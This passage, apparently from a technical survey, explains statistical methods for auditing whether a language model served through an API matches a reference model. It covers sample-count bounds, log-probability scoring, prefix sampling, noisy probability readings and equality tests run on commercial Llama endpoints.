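For the one-state automaton above and a reject threshold of 0.3, their formula gives a sample size of about 140,000 texts if the two letters are equally likely, and about 600 at most if 95% of the letters are a's. The general √k/ε2² rate gives 5.8 million in both cases when applied to all texts of up to 37 letters, a cutoff that leaves out about the same tail.

Canonne and colleagues extended this to tolerant testing in 2021 and stated their result for any fixed Q over the natural numbers. Their detailed proof covers only finite lists and loses factors that depend on the logarithm of the list's length. Treating the tail as one outcome turns an infinite list into a finite one, which closes part of the gap between the stated result and the proof.

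The 2026 paper makes the more careful claim that it is the first to use the structure of automata for this purpose. That structure lets the auditor calculate where to cut, but it doesn't reduce the number of texts that remain. Agarwal and colleagues conjecture in their 2025 paper that a closer analysis of the automaton would give lower sample counts.

### From a transformer to an automaton

The test needs a reference automaton, and the 2026 paper proposes extracting one from a transformer with a single attention layer. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. At each position, attention takes a weighted average of vectors from the tokens so far. The weights depend on how well each token matches the current one.

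The proposed approach first rewrites this average as a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. The memory holds the running average and the logarithm of the total weight. The paper's construction mistakenly divides by the total weight twice, but this is easy to correct. A bigger complication is that the weights depend on the last token, so the network must either start again whenever a new token arrives or keep a separate average for every token in the vocabulary.

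The next step is to build a Hankel matrix, which has a row for every beginning of a text and a column for every ending. Each entry is the network's value for the beginning and ending joined together. For the test, this value should be the probability of the whole text. By a classical theorem, an automaton with d states can compute these values exactly if and only if the matrix has rank d. After reading a beginning, such an automaton stores only d numbers, and the value for every ending is a weighted sum of them, so every row is a combination of d basic rows. If the rank is too high, the method keeps the r strongest patterns in the matrix and derives an approximate automaton with r states from them.

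The matrix has 23 billion entries when the vocabulary has 151,643 tokens and beginnings and endings are at most one token long. The method needs another matrix of the same size for every token, or about 3.5 × 10^15 numbers in total. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such computational demands prevented them from implementing the approach or evaluating it on real transformers.

Even with unlimited computing power, the extracted automaton might not be a valid reference. The identity test requires non-negative weights, but the extraction can produce negative ones. Some texts could then have negative "probabilities", and no general algorithm can rule this out. Small errors also add up over many texts. The paper bounds the error on each text separately, but for a total l1 error of 0.1 over 6.4 × 10^51 texts, the average error per text can be at most about 10^-53. The paper's guarantee for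 the l1 distance assumes that the total error is small.

It is doubtful that a small automaton can come close to a real language model. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, consider hidden Markov models, a kind of weighted automaton, too simple to generate meaningful language. The best evidence for a simple structure concerns logits, the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. The same paper reports that logits have much more structure than the raw probabilities. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) arranges logits in a matrix similar to the Hankel matrix, with a row for each beginning and a column for each combination of a continuation and a next token.

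Even for logits, the approximation improves slowly as the rank grows. Golowich and colleagues measured it on OLMo2-1b, a small open model, using 4,000 beginnings and 4,000 continuations of up to 20 tokens. The average error fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1, so halving it would take about a thousand times the rank. A low-rank model of logits is also not a weighted automaton, because although it updates its memory linearly, as an automaton does, it then applies the softmax, which is nonlinear, at every token. Golowich and colleagues also applied a simplified version of their learning algorithm to Tinystories-8M, a small model that generates stories, and obtained a model of rank 4,000 that generates readable sentences. The algorithm doesn't need texts to repeat in a sample, because it chooses beginnings and reads the logits of every possible next token.

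## Measuring the distance from token probabilities

An auditor who can read token probabilities under both models can estimate the TV distance to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, from 738 texts, regardless of how long the texts are or how many are possible. No text has to appear twice, because log-probability access gives the auditor each text's probability under P and Q. An auditor with only samples can learn a text's probability only from how often it appears.

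### Scoring one text at a time

The differences P(x) − Q(x) add up to zero over all texts, so the positive ones add up to half the l1 distance, which is the TV distance:

TV = Σ max(0, P(x) − Q(x))

Taking P(x) out of each term turns the sum into an average over texts drawn from P:

TV = Σ P(x) × max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x)) = E[ max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x)) ]

Dividing by P(x) is safe because the model never produces a text with P(x) = 0. Each text gets a score between 0 and 1, with 0 if the text is at least as likely under the reference as under the model, and 1 if the reference never produces it. In the survey example, "Agree" scores 1 − 0.40/0.50 = 0.2 and the other answers score 0. Half of the model's replies are "Agree", so the average score is 0.10, which is the TV distance.

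To get the probability of a longer text, the auditor multiplies its token probabilities. The reply "Yes." from the first section had token probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 under P, so P(x) is 0.27. If Q gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5 and agrees with P on the other two tokens, Q(x) is 0.225 and the score is about 0.17. The products for long texts are too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so programs add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead.

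Price and colleagues give the full procedure:

1. Draw N texts from P.
2. For each text, add up the log-probabilities of its tokens under P, and do the same under Q.
3. Subtract the first sum from the second and exponentiate the result to get Q(x)/P(x).
4. Average the scores max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x)).

Because the scores are independent and lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that their average is off by α or more to 2 exp(−2Nα²). Setting this equal to δ gives

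N = ln(2/δ) / (2α²)

In the earlier example of a model that produced only half of the reference's million texts, a hundred replies were too few to justify either verdict. With token probabilities, we can see that each reply is twice as likely under P as under Q, so each scores exactly 0.5, the TV distance.

### From an estimate to a verdict

The thresholds ε1 and ε2 are l1 distances, while the average score estimates TV. In TV, the point halfway between the thresholds is (ε1 + ε2)/4, and each threshold is (ε2 − ε1)/4 away from it. The auditor therefore sets α = (ε2 − ε1)/4 and accepts if the average score is at most (ε1 + ε2)/4. In terms of the thresholds, the number of texts is

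N = 8 ln(2/δ) / (ε2 − ε1)²

For ε1 = 0.2, ε2 = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, α is 0.05 and the auditor needs 738 texts. The test accepts if their average score is at most 0.15.

| Accept threshold ε1 | Reject threshold ε2 | Failure probability δ | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 738 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 738 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | one in a million | 2,902 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 11,805 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 73,778 |

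For a model with two equally likely choices at each of 50 tokens, a tolerant test with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3 needs 738 replies when token probabilities are available, compared with around 40 trillion with sample-only access.

These figures are somewhat conservative. An auditor who wants only a verdict can replace ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ), which lowers 738 to 600, because at any given distance only an error in one direction can make the verdict wrong. When both thresholds are small, Bernstein's inequality gives a much larger reduction because it takes variance into account, and scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.015 can't vary much. It lowers the last figure in the table from about 74,000 to about 4,900.

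### Why accepting costs no more than rejecting

With token probabilities, the auditor doesn't need to search for the event whose probability differs most between P and Q. That event is the set of texts more likely under P than under Q, and the auditor can check whether a text belongs to it by comparing the text's probabilities under P and Q.

The average score therefore gives both an upper and a lower bound on the TV distance. If 738 texts have an average score of 0.07, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the distance is between 0.02 and 0.12. The margin of error is the same in both directions, so the number of texts needed for either verdict depends only on the gap between the thresholds.

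The idea comes from Canonne and Rubinfeld (2014), who studied testers that can both sample from a distribution and look up the probability of any outcome. One of their examples was Google's published model of five-word sequences in English, which was released with the texts it was built from. They gave the scoring test for a uniform reference, with the cut-off halfway between the thresholds, and extended it to any known reference and to the case where both distributions are unknown.

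They also proved that the test needs on the order of 1/(ε2 − ε1)² samples and look-ups when the accept threshold ε1 is not small. In their hard case, the outcomes form pairs of blocks, and a coin toss decides whether each pair is balanced or lopsided. The distance from uniform depends on the share of lopsided pairs. Each sample or look-up reveals at most one toss, so measuring the distance is as hard as measuring a coin's bias.

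Testing for an exact match requires even fewer texts, on the order of 1/ε2. If the TV distance is 0.2, texts that are more likely under P than under Q make up at least 20% of P's output. A sample of 14 texts from P has a more than 95% chance of including at least one such text, which is enough to prove that P differs from Q. However, the test has no tolerance, so an honest server would probably fail on the first text because its probabilities fluctuate slightly.

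The tolerant test still works when the probabilities have small errors. Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Distance Approximation for Structured High-Dimensional Distributions via Learning*, show that order 1/α² samples are still enough when both sets of probabilities have a relative error of order α. For example, if every text's probability is within 1% of the truth under both models, no score changes by more than about 0.02. The 1% applies to the probability of the whole text, so if all the errors in a 500-token text go the same way, each token's probability has to be accurate to about 0.002%. Random errors partly cancel, and the auditor can reduce them further by averaging repeated readings, as the next section describes.

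### How many readings are necessary

The number of texts needed doesn't depend on their length L, but the number of queries per text does. Price and colleagues count each reading of a next-token distribution as one query. By that count, drawing a text and computing its probability under both models takes 3L queries, so the total is of order L/α² for a fixed failure probability. For 738 texts of 500 tokens, that is about 1.1 million queries. An API that returns log-probabilities with its replies provides many of these readings in a single request, so far fewer requests may be needed.

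In a test on two artificial distributions over 128-bit sequences with a known TV distance of 0.388, the procedure's average error shrank in proportion to N^−0.493, close to the theoretical exponent of −0.5.

They also prove that every method needs at least order L/α² queries on some pair of models. Their hard case uses texts of L bits. The first few bits select a block, and each block has a secret sequence of bits that both models always generate, up to the last bit. In some blocks, the last bit is a fair coin flip under both models. In the rest, called split blocks, one model always outputs 0 and the other always outputs 1. The TV distance is the share of blocks that are split.

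To tell whether a block is split, the auditor must read the probabilities just before the last bit, which requires knowing the entire secret sequence. Each reading reveals only a bit or so of that sequence, so checking one block takes on the order of L readings. The auditor must also check on the order of 1/α² blocks to estimate the share that are split to within α, just as it would take that many tosses to measure a coin's bias. The total is therefore on the order of L/α² readings. For some pairs of models, then, checking only a few positions in each text doesn't save work.

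### When an API scores only its own replies

Log-probabilities for an API's own replies are enough if the reference is an open-weight model. The auditor draws texts from the API, keeps the log-probabilities that come with them, and computes Q(x) on a local copy. The formula also works with P and Q exchanged:

TV = E[ max(0, 1 − P(x)/Q(x)) ], for x drawn from Q

An auditor can therefore also draw the texts locally and have the API score them, if it accepts supplied text.

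The method fails if both models are behind APIs that score only their own replies, because the auditor then sees both probabilities for a text only if both models happen to produce it. *Probability–Revealing Samples* (Onak and Sun, 2018) studies this weaker access, in which each sample comes with its own probability. It gives algorithms for testing and for estimating TV distance that use within a constant factor of the fewest samples possible when k is large enough.

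The number of replies needed can again grow with k. Suppose each of two models spreads its probability evenly over a million texts, and the auditor wants to know whether the two sets of texts are identical or have no text in common. Every reply has a reported probability of one in a million in both cases, so only a text that both models produce can settle the question. Finding one takes about 1,000 replies from each model, or about 30 million if each set has 10^15 texts.

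### When only the reference's probabilities are available

An auditor often has texts of uncertain origin, without their probabilities, and a local copy of the model suspected of generating them. Canonne, Pote and Sarkar (2025) built Anubis for this case in *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models*. Given a set of code samples and a target model, Anubis decides between the hypotheses that at least UB% of the samples come from the target and that at most LB% do.

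These percentages correspond only loosely to l1 thresholds. If a share u of the samples comes from the target Q and the rest from another model, the mixture's l1 distance from Q is (1 − u) times the other model's distance from Q. A set with at least 90% target code is therefore within 0.2 of Q. A set with at most 30% is at least 0.7 times as far from Q as the other model, so it may still be close to Q if the two models are similar.

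Anubis draws as many samples from the target as there are in the set, then works as follows:

1. It sorts both sets of samples into buckets by their probability under the target. Each bucket covers a factor of two, and a leftover bucket holds the least likely texts, up to 5% of the samples.
2. A global test compares how the two sets are spread over the buckets and rejects if the cumulative shares differ too much at any point.
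3. A local test looks inside each bucket. If text x appears a times in one set and b times in the other, it adds ((a − b)² − a − b)/max(a + b, 1) to the bucket's total. Anubis rejects if any bucket's total is too high.

GPT-2's tokenizer can write "a!=b" as three tokens or as four, so the probability of a single token sequence isn't the text's full probability. Anubis searches short stretches of the text for alternative tokenizations and adds their probabilities, which gives a lower bound on the full probability.

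Canonne and colleagues tested Anubis on 164 short Python problems, with 2,000 solutions per problem from each of three small models. They mixed solutions from Stable-Code with solutions from a target model, either DeepSeek-Coder or CodeGemma, in different proportions. They measured AUROC, the probability that Anubis ranks a random set from the high-share group above one from the low-share group, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The AUROC was above 0.9 when UB was 90 or 100 and LB was between 10 and 30. Anubis did better than DetectGPT, an earlier detector of machine-written text, in every comparison. The paper also reports at least 80% reliability with as few as 1,000 samples.

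These results don't show that Anubis could detect a small change to a model, because Stable-Code is a different model from either target, and an AUROC measures ranking without fixing a cut-off or a false alarm rate. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than the scoring test's. Since Anubis has no probabilities under P, the number of samples its theorem requires still grows with k, at about the rate given earlier for tolerant testing. The theorem also assumes a nearly uniform reference and an accept threshold far below the reject threshold.

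The local test is also less useful for long texts. A text that appears only once in the two sets combined adds (1 − 1)/1 = 0 to its bucket's total, so if no text repeats, the local test always passes and only the global test can reject. Short solutions to simple programming problems probably repeat often enough for the local test to help, but 500-token replies rarely would.

### Missing and misreported probabilities

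When the auditor draws texts from the reference and has the API score them, some tokens may not be on the API's list of the 5 or 20 most probable. The auditor then knows only that such a token's probability is no higher than the lowest one listed. Chauvin and colleagues use that lowest value for missing tokens. This is reasonable for detecting changes over time, but here it can make P(x) too high and the estimated distance too small.

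The auditor can instead calculate each affected score twice, once with the highest possible probability and once with zero, to get a range for the distance. After allowing for sampling error, the auditor can reject if the lower end is high enough or accept if the upper end is low enough. But the range widens quickly as texts get longer. If one token in 1,000 is missing from the lists, about 5% of 50-token texts and 39% of 500-token texts contain at least one missing token, and the range can be as wide as that share.

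The server's sampling temperature can also make the reported probabilities misleading. Suppose the audited model and the reference both report 0.6 for "Yes" and 0.4 for "No", but the API samples from the audited model at temperature 0.5. The audited model then answers "Yes" 69% of the time, so its TV distance from the reference at temperature 1 is 0.09. Every score is still zero, because the reported probabilities are identical. An auditor who knows the temperature can recalculate the probabilities, but only with the full list of tokens that the server samples from.

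Even a server that the auditor controls can return wrong probabilities. Price and colleagues tested the built-in scoring functions of vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running open-weight models, on 500-token texts that each program had just generated. SGLang's function assigned zero probability to 37% of its texts, and vLLM's to 0.6%. The programs use different code for scoring and generating, which can produce small numerical differences. When sampling is limited to the top 20 tokens, these differences can move a generated token out of the top 20, which gives the whole text zero probability. Repeating the scoring doesn't help because the error is almost the same each time.

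They make the program generate the text again, forcing it to choose each token in turn, and record the probabilities it computes. With this method, neither program gave zero probability to any of its own texts. Users of a commercial API usually can't do this, but they can check whether the API gives zero probability to its own replies.

A dishonest provider could report the reference's probabilities while sampling from a cheaper model, and every score would be zero. Chauvin and colleagues note that providers could also store old log-probabilities and return them after changing the model, though storing them for every possible request would take too much memory. To check the reported probabilities fully, the auditor would have to compare them with how often texts actually appear. This is an identity test with sample-only access, and the number of samples it needs grows with √k. Comparing buckets,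 as Anubis does, is a partial check that needs fewer samples. It can detect a substitute model because that model's replies may be unusually likely or unlikely under the reference.

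## Measuring the distance from next-token samples and noisy probabilities

An auditor who can choose the beginning of a reply can measure the TV distance without reading any token probabilities, by drawing the next token many times and counting how often each token appears. This takes far more queries than reading exact probabilities. For 500-token texts with 20 candidates per token and an error of 0.05 in TV, it takes about 2 billion draws instead of about 200,000 readings, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

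### Estimating a text's probability by counting

The reply "Yes." from the first section has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. Suppose the auditor draws 1,000 first tokens and gets "Yes" 612 times. Given "Yes" as the beginning, the model then produces a full stop in 493 of 1,000 draws, and given "Yes." it produces the end marker in 905 of 1,000. The estimated probability of the reply is 0.612 × 0.493 × 0.905, or about 0.273.

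The method works for long texts because single tokens repeat even when whole texts don't. If each token in a 50-token text has probability one half given the tokens before it, the whole text will almost never appear twice, but each token will appear in about half of the next-token samples drawn after those preceding tokens.

However, the errors at each token compound. After r draws, the frequency of a token with probability p has an average squared relative error of (1 − p)/(pr). This is large for rare tokens, but rare tokens also turn up less often in the texts being scored. When the model itself picks the token, the average over K candidates is

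Σ p(a) × (1 − p(a)) / (p(a) r) = (K − 1)/r

Over L tokens, the relative variance grows to (1 + (K − 1)/r)^L − 1, which is about LK/r when r is much larger than LK. For a 500-token text with 20 candidates per token, a million draws per token, or 500 million in total, give a typical relative error of about 10%.

### From arbitrary conditions to prefixes

Choosing a beginning is a restricted form of conditional sampling, which two groups of theorists introduced independently in 2013 and 2014. In general conditional sampling, the auditor chooses any set of outcomes and receives a sample from P restricted to that set.

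Conditional sampling makes some hard cases easy. In the earlier example, the reference spreads its probability evenly over a million texts and the model produces only half of them. The auditor can draw one text from the reference and one from the model, then sample from the model restricted to those two texts. About half the time, the reference's text is one that the model never produces, so the model returns the other text every time. If the model matched the reference, it would return each text about equally often. A few dozen queries are enough to distinguish the two cases.

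The table compares the number of queries needed with and without this power, leaving out constants and most logarithms. The exact-match rows come from the overview in *Tight Bounds for Equivalence Testing with Non-Adaptive Conditional Samples* (Kamath, 2026). The distance rows for conditional samples come from *On Distribution Testing in the Conditional Sampling Model* (Narayanan, 2020) and *Optimal mass estimation in the conditional sampling model* (Adar, Fischer and Levi, 2025). α is the reject threshold in TV in the exact-match rows and the allowed error in TV in the others.

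| Task | Samples only | Conditional samples |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, Q known | √k/α² | 1/α² |
| Exact match, Q unknown | the larger of k^(2/3)/α^(4/3) and √k/α² | (log log k)/α + 1/α⁵ |
| Distance, Q known | k/(α² log k) | 1/α⁴ |
| Distance, Q unknown | k/(α² log k) | (log log k)/α² + 1/α⁷ |

For a list of 10^255 texts, log log k is only about 6. These figures apply when the auditor can choose each set after seeing earlier answers. If the auditor has to list all the sets in advance, Kamath proves that testing whether two unknown distributions match exactly takes on the order of (log k)/α² queries.

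No text API offers such queries. Asking a model to reply with one of two given texts changes the prompt and therefore the distribution. *Improved Bounds for High-Dimensional Equivalence and Product Testing using Subcube Queries* (Adar, Fischer and Levi, 2024) calls the general form very powerful but not realistic. A more restricted version, the subcube query, fixes the symbols at some positions and samples the rest. A language model writes from left to right, so an auditor can fix only the first few positions. This is called a prefix query, and prefix sampling access provides it.

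*Tolerant Testing of High-Dimensional Samplers with Subcube Conditioning* (Kumar, Meel and Pote, 2023) gave the first tolerant test for two unknown distributions in this line of work, using only prefix queries. The test draws about 1/α² texts from Q and estimates each text's probability under both models. At each position, it keeps drawing next tokens until the text's own token has appeared about L/α² times; needing more draws indicates that the token is less likely.

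A text drawn from Q may contain a token that P almost never produces, and waiting for that token could take arbitrarily long. The test therefore works with a slightly altered P. With a probability of order α/L, it replaces the next token with one picked at random from the whole vocabulary of V tokens. This moves P by at most order α in TV and gives every token a probability of at least order α/(LV). The total is then

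1/α² texts × L positions × L/α² appearances × LV/α draws = L³V/α⁵

For 500-token texts, a vocabulary of 151,643 and α = 0.05, that is about 6 × 10^19 draws.

### A score that tolerates rough estimates

Price and colleagues avoid altering P by using a different formula for the distance:

TV = E[ |P(x) − Q(x)| / (P(x) + Q(x)) ]

Here a fair coin decides which model writes each text x. In the survey example, the scores are 0.10/0.90 for "Agree", 0.05/0.65 for "Neither" and 0.05/0.45 for "Disagree". Multiplying each score by the average of the two models' probabilities for that answer and adding the results gives 0.10, the TV distance.

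Errors in the estimated probabilities change this score by at most four times the sum of the errors divided by P(x) + Q(x). The auditor therefore doesn't need an accurate estimate of the smaller probability. If a text is a thousand times more likely under P than under Q, its score is 0.998. An estimate of zero for Q(x) raises the score to 1, and an estimate twice too high lowers it to 0.996. The auditor never has to wait for a token that one model rarely produces, and the work required depends on the number of candidates K instead of the vocabulary size V.

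With r draws per token, the typical error in the score is of order √(LK/r). Scoring more texts doesn't remove this error, because the formula takes an absolute difference. Even if P equals Q, the two estimates differ a little, so every text gets a positive score. The straightforward remedy is to take LK/α² draws per token (4 million in the example) for about 1/α² = 400 texts, which requires L²K/α⁴, or 800 billion, draws in total.

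### Many rough scores and a few accurate ones

To reduce this total, Price and colleagues adapt multilevel Monte Carlo, an established statistical technique. Let Z₀ be a rough score based on LK draws per token, which is 10,000 here. Z₁ uses twice as many draws, Z₂ four times as many, and so on up to Z₉, which is accurate enough for α = 0.05. The average of Z₉ can be written as

average of Z₀ + average of (Z₁ − Z₀) + … + average of (Z₉ − Z₈)

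The auditor estimates each term from its own set of texts. The two scores in a difference must belong to the same text, so that variation between texts cancels and only the estimation errors remain. These errors shrink as the scores become more accurate. From one level to the next, the variance of the difference halves and the cost per text doubles, so the auditor can halve the number of texts:

| Level | Draws per token | Texts | Total draws |
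|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 400 | 2 billion |
| 3 | 80,000 | 50 | 2 billion |
| 6 | 640,000 | 6 | 2 billion |

Each level takes about L²K/α² draws. The whole estimate takes the same number up to a factor of log²(1/α) and another of log(1/δ), where δ is the failure probability. The first factor is significant in the example, which has ten levels, each needing about ten times as many texts to keep the combined random error near α. The total is then around 200 billion draws, a quarter of the 800 billion for the straightforward method, and the advantage grows as α shrinks.

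An error of 0.05 in TV is small enough for l1 thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3. The next table shows how the number of samples needed depends on length for K = 20, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Tokens L | From next-token samples | From exact probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 400 |
| 10 | 800,000 | 4,000 |
| 50 | 20 million | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 billion | 200,000 |

For ten-token replies, a tolerant test that sees only complete texts needs around 440 billion of them, which is infeasible. The test becomes practical if the auditor can choose the beginning of a text and sample the next token. For 500-token replies, it is impractical again because the auditor has to supply 250 tokens on average before each draw. The 2 billion draws needed would mean sending the API 500 billion tokens, unless it returns many draws per request.

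K can be slightly larger than the server's stated limit, because small fluctuations change which tokens the server lists from one query to the next. Price and colleagues repeated queries up to 64 times on five Qwen models with a limit of 20 tokens. The combined lists were 3–5% longer than the limit on four of the models and about 10% longer on the fifth.

### The open factor of L

Price and colleagues also prove that any method needs at least on the order of LK/(α² log K) draws. In their hard case, both models produce a "stay" token with probability 1 − 1/L at each position. Otherwise they produce one of K − 1 labels, after which the rest of the text is fixed. The models differ only in their label distributions, and the TV distance between their texts is at least 63% of the distance between those distributions. Jiao and colleagues' result for finite lists implies that the auditor must see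 on the order of K/(α² log K) labels. Each draw produces a label with probability 1/L, so the auditor needs L times as many draws.

In the 500-token example, this lower bound is about 1.3 million draws, while the method uses 2 billion. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the two differ by a factor of L, and nobody knows which is closer to the number of draws needed.

Adar (2026) shows in *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples* that, when the alphabet has two symbols, estimating one text's probability to within a relative error of α takes on the order of L²/α² prefix queries, and that no method does better. Closing the gap from above with a distance estimator that needs fewer than L² draws would therefore probably take a new approach, one that doesn't estimate the probability of any single text.

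### Checking for an exact match

The cost is much lower if the accept threshold is zero. For texts of L bits, the 2024 paper by Adar, Fischer and Levi gives a test that needs on the order of L/α² prefix queries, up to logarithms. That is 200,000 for L = 500 and a reject threshold of 0.05 in TV. It works as follows:

1. Draw a text from one model and cut it off at a random position.
2. Draw the next bit many times from both models after this beginning, and check whether the frequencies differ.
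3. Repeat with other beginnings, and reject if any of them shows a clear difference.

If p and q are the two models' probabilities of a 1 at that position, detecting the difference takes about 1/D draws, where

D = (p − q)² / ((p + q)(2 − p − q))

When the TV distance is α, averaging D over beginnings at each position and summing over all positions gives at least α²/(24 log(2L/α)). This total may come from small differences everywhere or from large ones in a few places, so the test checks a few beginnings with many draws each and many beginnings with few draws each.

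Allowing a larger total doesn't make this test tolerant, because the total doesn't track the TV distance. Suppose two models agree unless the first bit takes a value that has probability 0.01, after which they nearly always disagree on the other 499 bits. The TV distance is about 0.01, but the total is almost 5. If instead each of 500 independent bits is 1 with probability 0.50 under one model and 0.55 under the other, the TV distance is about 0.74, but the total is only 1.25.

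For larger alphabets, the complexity grows by a factor of the logarithm of the alphabet size, which is about 17 for Qwen's vocabulary. This version also needs a stronger kind of query, which restricts the next token to a chosen part of the vocabulary.

### Noisy probabilities

Because reported token probabilities fluctuate, they fall between exact probabilities and single draws. Price and colleagues treat all three with one model. Each query returns an estimate p̂ of the next-token distribution p that is correct on average, and its noise is measured by the relative variance:

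σ² = average of Var( p̂(a)/p(a) ), over tokens a drawn from p

Exact probabilities have σ = 0. A single drawn token also counts as an estimate, one that gives probability 1 to that token and 0 to the rest. It is correct on average, and its σ² is the number of possible tokens minus one, which is less than K. The multilevel method works for any value in between and costs, up to logarithms,

(L + L²σ²)/α²

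| Each query returns | σ² | Queries for L = 500, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | 0 | 200,000 |
| Probabilities with σ = 0.019 | 0.00036 | 236,000 |
| Probabilities with σ = 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.2 million |
| One of 20 candidate tokens | about 20 | 2 billion |

The value of 0.019 comes from a measurement on vLLM running a small Qwen model with 256 texts per batch. Noise becomes the main factor in the resources required only when σ² exceeds 1/L, or when σ exceeds about 0.045 for 500 tokens. Even quite noisy log-probabilities are therefore far more useful than samples.

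The noise depends on the software and on how busy the server is. Price and colleagues tested three implementations of attention. Two gave identical readings whenever a query ran alone, and became noisy only when the server processed it together with other requests. The third was noisy even when the query ran alone. The noise also varied widely between positions, and at about one position in a hundred the variance was at least 12 times the average.

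If the auditor ignores this noise, the measured distance is too large, and even a model compared with itself seems to differ. Averaging repeated readings shows how much of the distance is real. Price and colleagues compared an automatic setting with the attention implementation it selects, and the estimated distance kept falling as they averaged more readings. For two different implementations, it settled at a positive value.

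Averaging relies on independent readings, but readings from real servers are only approximately independent. On vLLM, readings taken close together had correlations of up to 0.08, positive or negative, and readings from SGLang drifted slowly. After shuffling the order of the readings, Price and colleagues considered these effects small enough to ignore.

### When only the reference has exact probabilities

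The method needs little change when the auditor runs an open-weight reference model locally and the API provides only samples. For each text, the auditor flips a coin to choose whether the API or the reference model generates it. The auditor then computes Q(x) with the reference model and estimates P(x) by repeatedly sampling the next token from the API at each position in the text.

Price and colleagues show that the squared error of the score is then of order

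L σ_P²/r_P + L σ_Q²/r_Q

where r_P and r_Q are the numbers of queries per token to each model. With σ_Q = 0, the second term vanishes and one local reading per token is enough. The first term is unchanged, so the API must still supply on the order of L²K/α² draws. The local copy removes roughly half the total, and it is the cheaper half.

Jiao and colleagues' lower bound also still holds, because it applies even when one of the two distributions is known. Log-probabilities for the API's own replies would reduce the number of samples needed far more, because they allow the scoring test from the previous section.

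### The measured cost of having only samples

Price and colleagues tested these methods on the previous section's two artificial distributions over 128-bit sequences. With noise of σ = 0.04, four levels matched the accuracy of 256 readings per token while using about a seventh as many readings. At σ = 0.5 and 0.8, fewer levels worked better because the rough scores were so poor that subtracting them no longer reduced the variance.

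The auditor can find this out in advance from a small pilot sample. On real 2,000-token texts, levels chosen from a pilot of 64 texts reduced the work by a factor of 4.4 compared with a single number of readings chosen from the same pilot, but by a factor of only 1.3 compared with the best single number chosen in hindsight.

They then ran the same estimator on the artificial distributions, using either exact probabilities or samples. To reach a typical error of 0.05, it needed about 600 times as many queries with samples as with exact probabilities. The formulas without constants predict a factor of LK, which is 256 here. The gap widens as the required accuracy increases, because halving the error took about four times as many queries with exact probabilities and about nine times as many with samples.

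Real texts are harder still because most of them contain at least one very unlikely token. In 500-token texts from a small Qwen model, the least likely token typically had a probability of about 0.0008, so it takes more than 1,000 draws on average to see such a token once. Price and colleagues tried a simple version of the method, with a fixed number of draws per token, on two servers whose TV distance they had measured as 0.586 from token probabilities. With 250,000 draws per text, or 500 per token, the method estimated the distance as only 0.16.

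The likely reason is that a single token missing from the draws makes the whole product zero. With 500 draws, a token of probability 0.0008 is missing about two times in three. When both models' estimates are zero, the method gives the text a score of zero, as if the models agreed on it. An auditor who uses too few draws could therefore accept a model that is far from the reference.

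## Equality tests run on commercial APIs

Researchers have tested commercial APIs with a few hundred replies per test, and sometimes with only a few tokens. The tests need so little data because they only check whether P equals Q. They have found many endpoints that differ from their reference, including 11 of the 31 Llama endpoints that Gao and colleagues audited in 2024.

### Model Equality Testing

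Gao and colleagues' test compares N prompt-reply pairs from the API with N from the reference. It uses a function called a kernel to measure how alike two replies are. They prefer the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two replies to the same prompt have the same token, so "The cat sat" and "The dog sat" score 2. Replies to different prompts score zero.

The test statistic estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a kernel k, it is

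MMD = average k within P + average k within Q − 2 × average k between P and Q

The MMD is large when each model's replies resemble each other more than they resemble the other model's replies. With a kernel that is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, the MMD compares matches as in the two-sample test described earlier. Long replies almost never repeat, and with 250 replies from each model, this kernel detected altered models only about 5% of the time. The Hamming kernel also uses partial matches.

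The auditor still has to know how large the estimate can get by chance. Gao and colleagues simulate this by drawing both samples from the reference 1,000 times, and they reject equality if the observed estimate is above 95% of the simulated ones. An auditor with few reference replies can instead pool the two samples, randomly reassign the replies to the two models, and recompute the estimate, repeating this many times. Both methods reject about 5% of the time when P equals Q.

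The table shows how often the test detected altered models when it used ten replies to each of 25 Wikipedia prompts. The median detection rate over the main simulations was 77.4%.

| Model | Watermarked | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 79% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 8% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 30% | 89% |
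| Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 6% | 12% |

Larger changes were easier to detect. The test always detected a swap between model families, and nearly always detected a temperature of 0.5 or 1.5 in place of 1. Detection also depended heavily on the prompts. The test detected an 8-bit model 11% of the time with English passages and 100% of the time with French passages.

### The discrepancy and the l1 distance

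A large MMD proves that the l1 distance is large. If the kernel's values lie between −B and B, and d is the l1 distance on one prompt, then

MMD = Σ Σ (P(y) − Q(y)) (P(y′) − Q(y′)) k(y, y′) ≤ B d²

where the sums run over all pairs of replies y and y′. Since d is at most 2, the MMD is at most 2B times the l1 distance.

The bound is tighter for the Hamming kernel. Dividing the kernel by the reply length L, so that identical replies score 1, gives

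MMD = (1/L) Σᵢ Σᵥ (Pᵢ(v) − Qᵢ(v))²

where Pᵢ(v) is the probability that position i holds token v. Looking at one position groups the texts, so the l1 distance there is at most d. The differences at a position also sum to zero, which limits their squares to a total of d²/2. The MMD is therefore at most d²/2, and an MMD of 0.03 on one prompt proves an l1 distance of at least 0.24. As an average over many prompts, 0.03 may prove a distance of only 0.03, because the whole difference could lie in a few of them.

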